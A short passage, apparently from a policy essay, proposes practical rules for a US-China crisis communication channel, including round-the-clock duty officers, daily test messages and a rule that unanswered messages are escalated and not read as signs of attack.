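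The two governments could make the channel useful before they agree on anything difficult. They could name duty officers available around the clock and send daily test messages to find broken links before a crisis. They also need a rule for silence. If Washington sends a warning and Beijing doesn't reply for six hours, American officials may take this as a sign of guilt, although the message may be sitting unread in an inbox, as OpenAI's did in Australia. Under the rule, an unanswered message could go to the next person on the other side's list, and neither government would treat silence as evidence of an attack.
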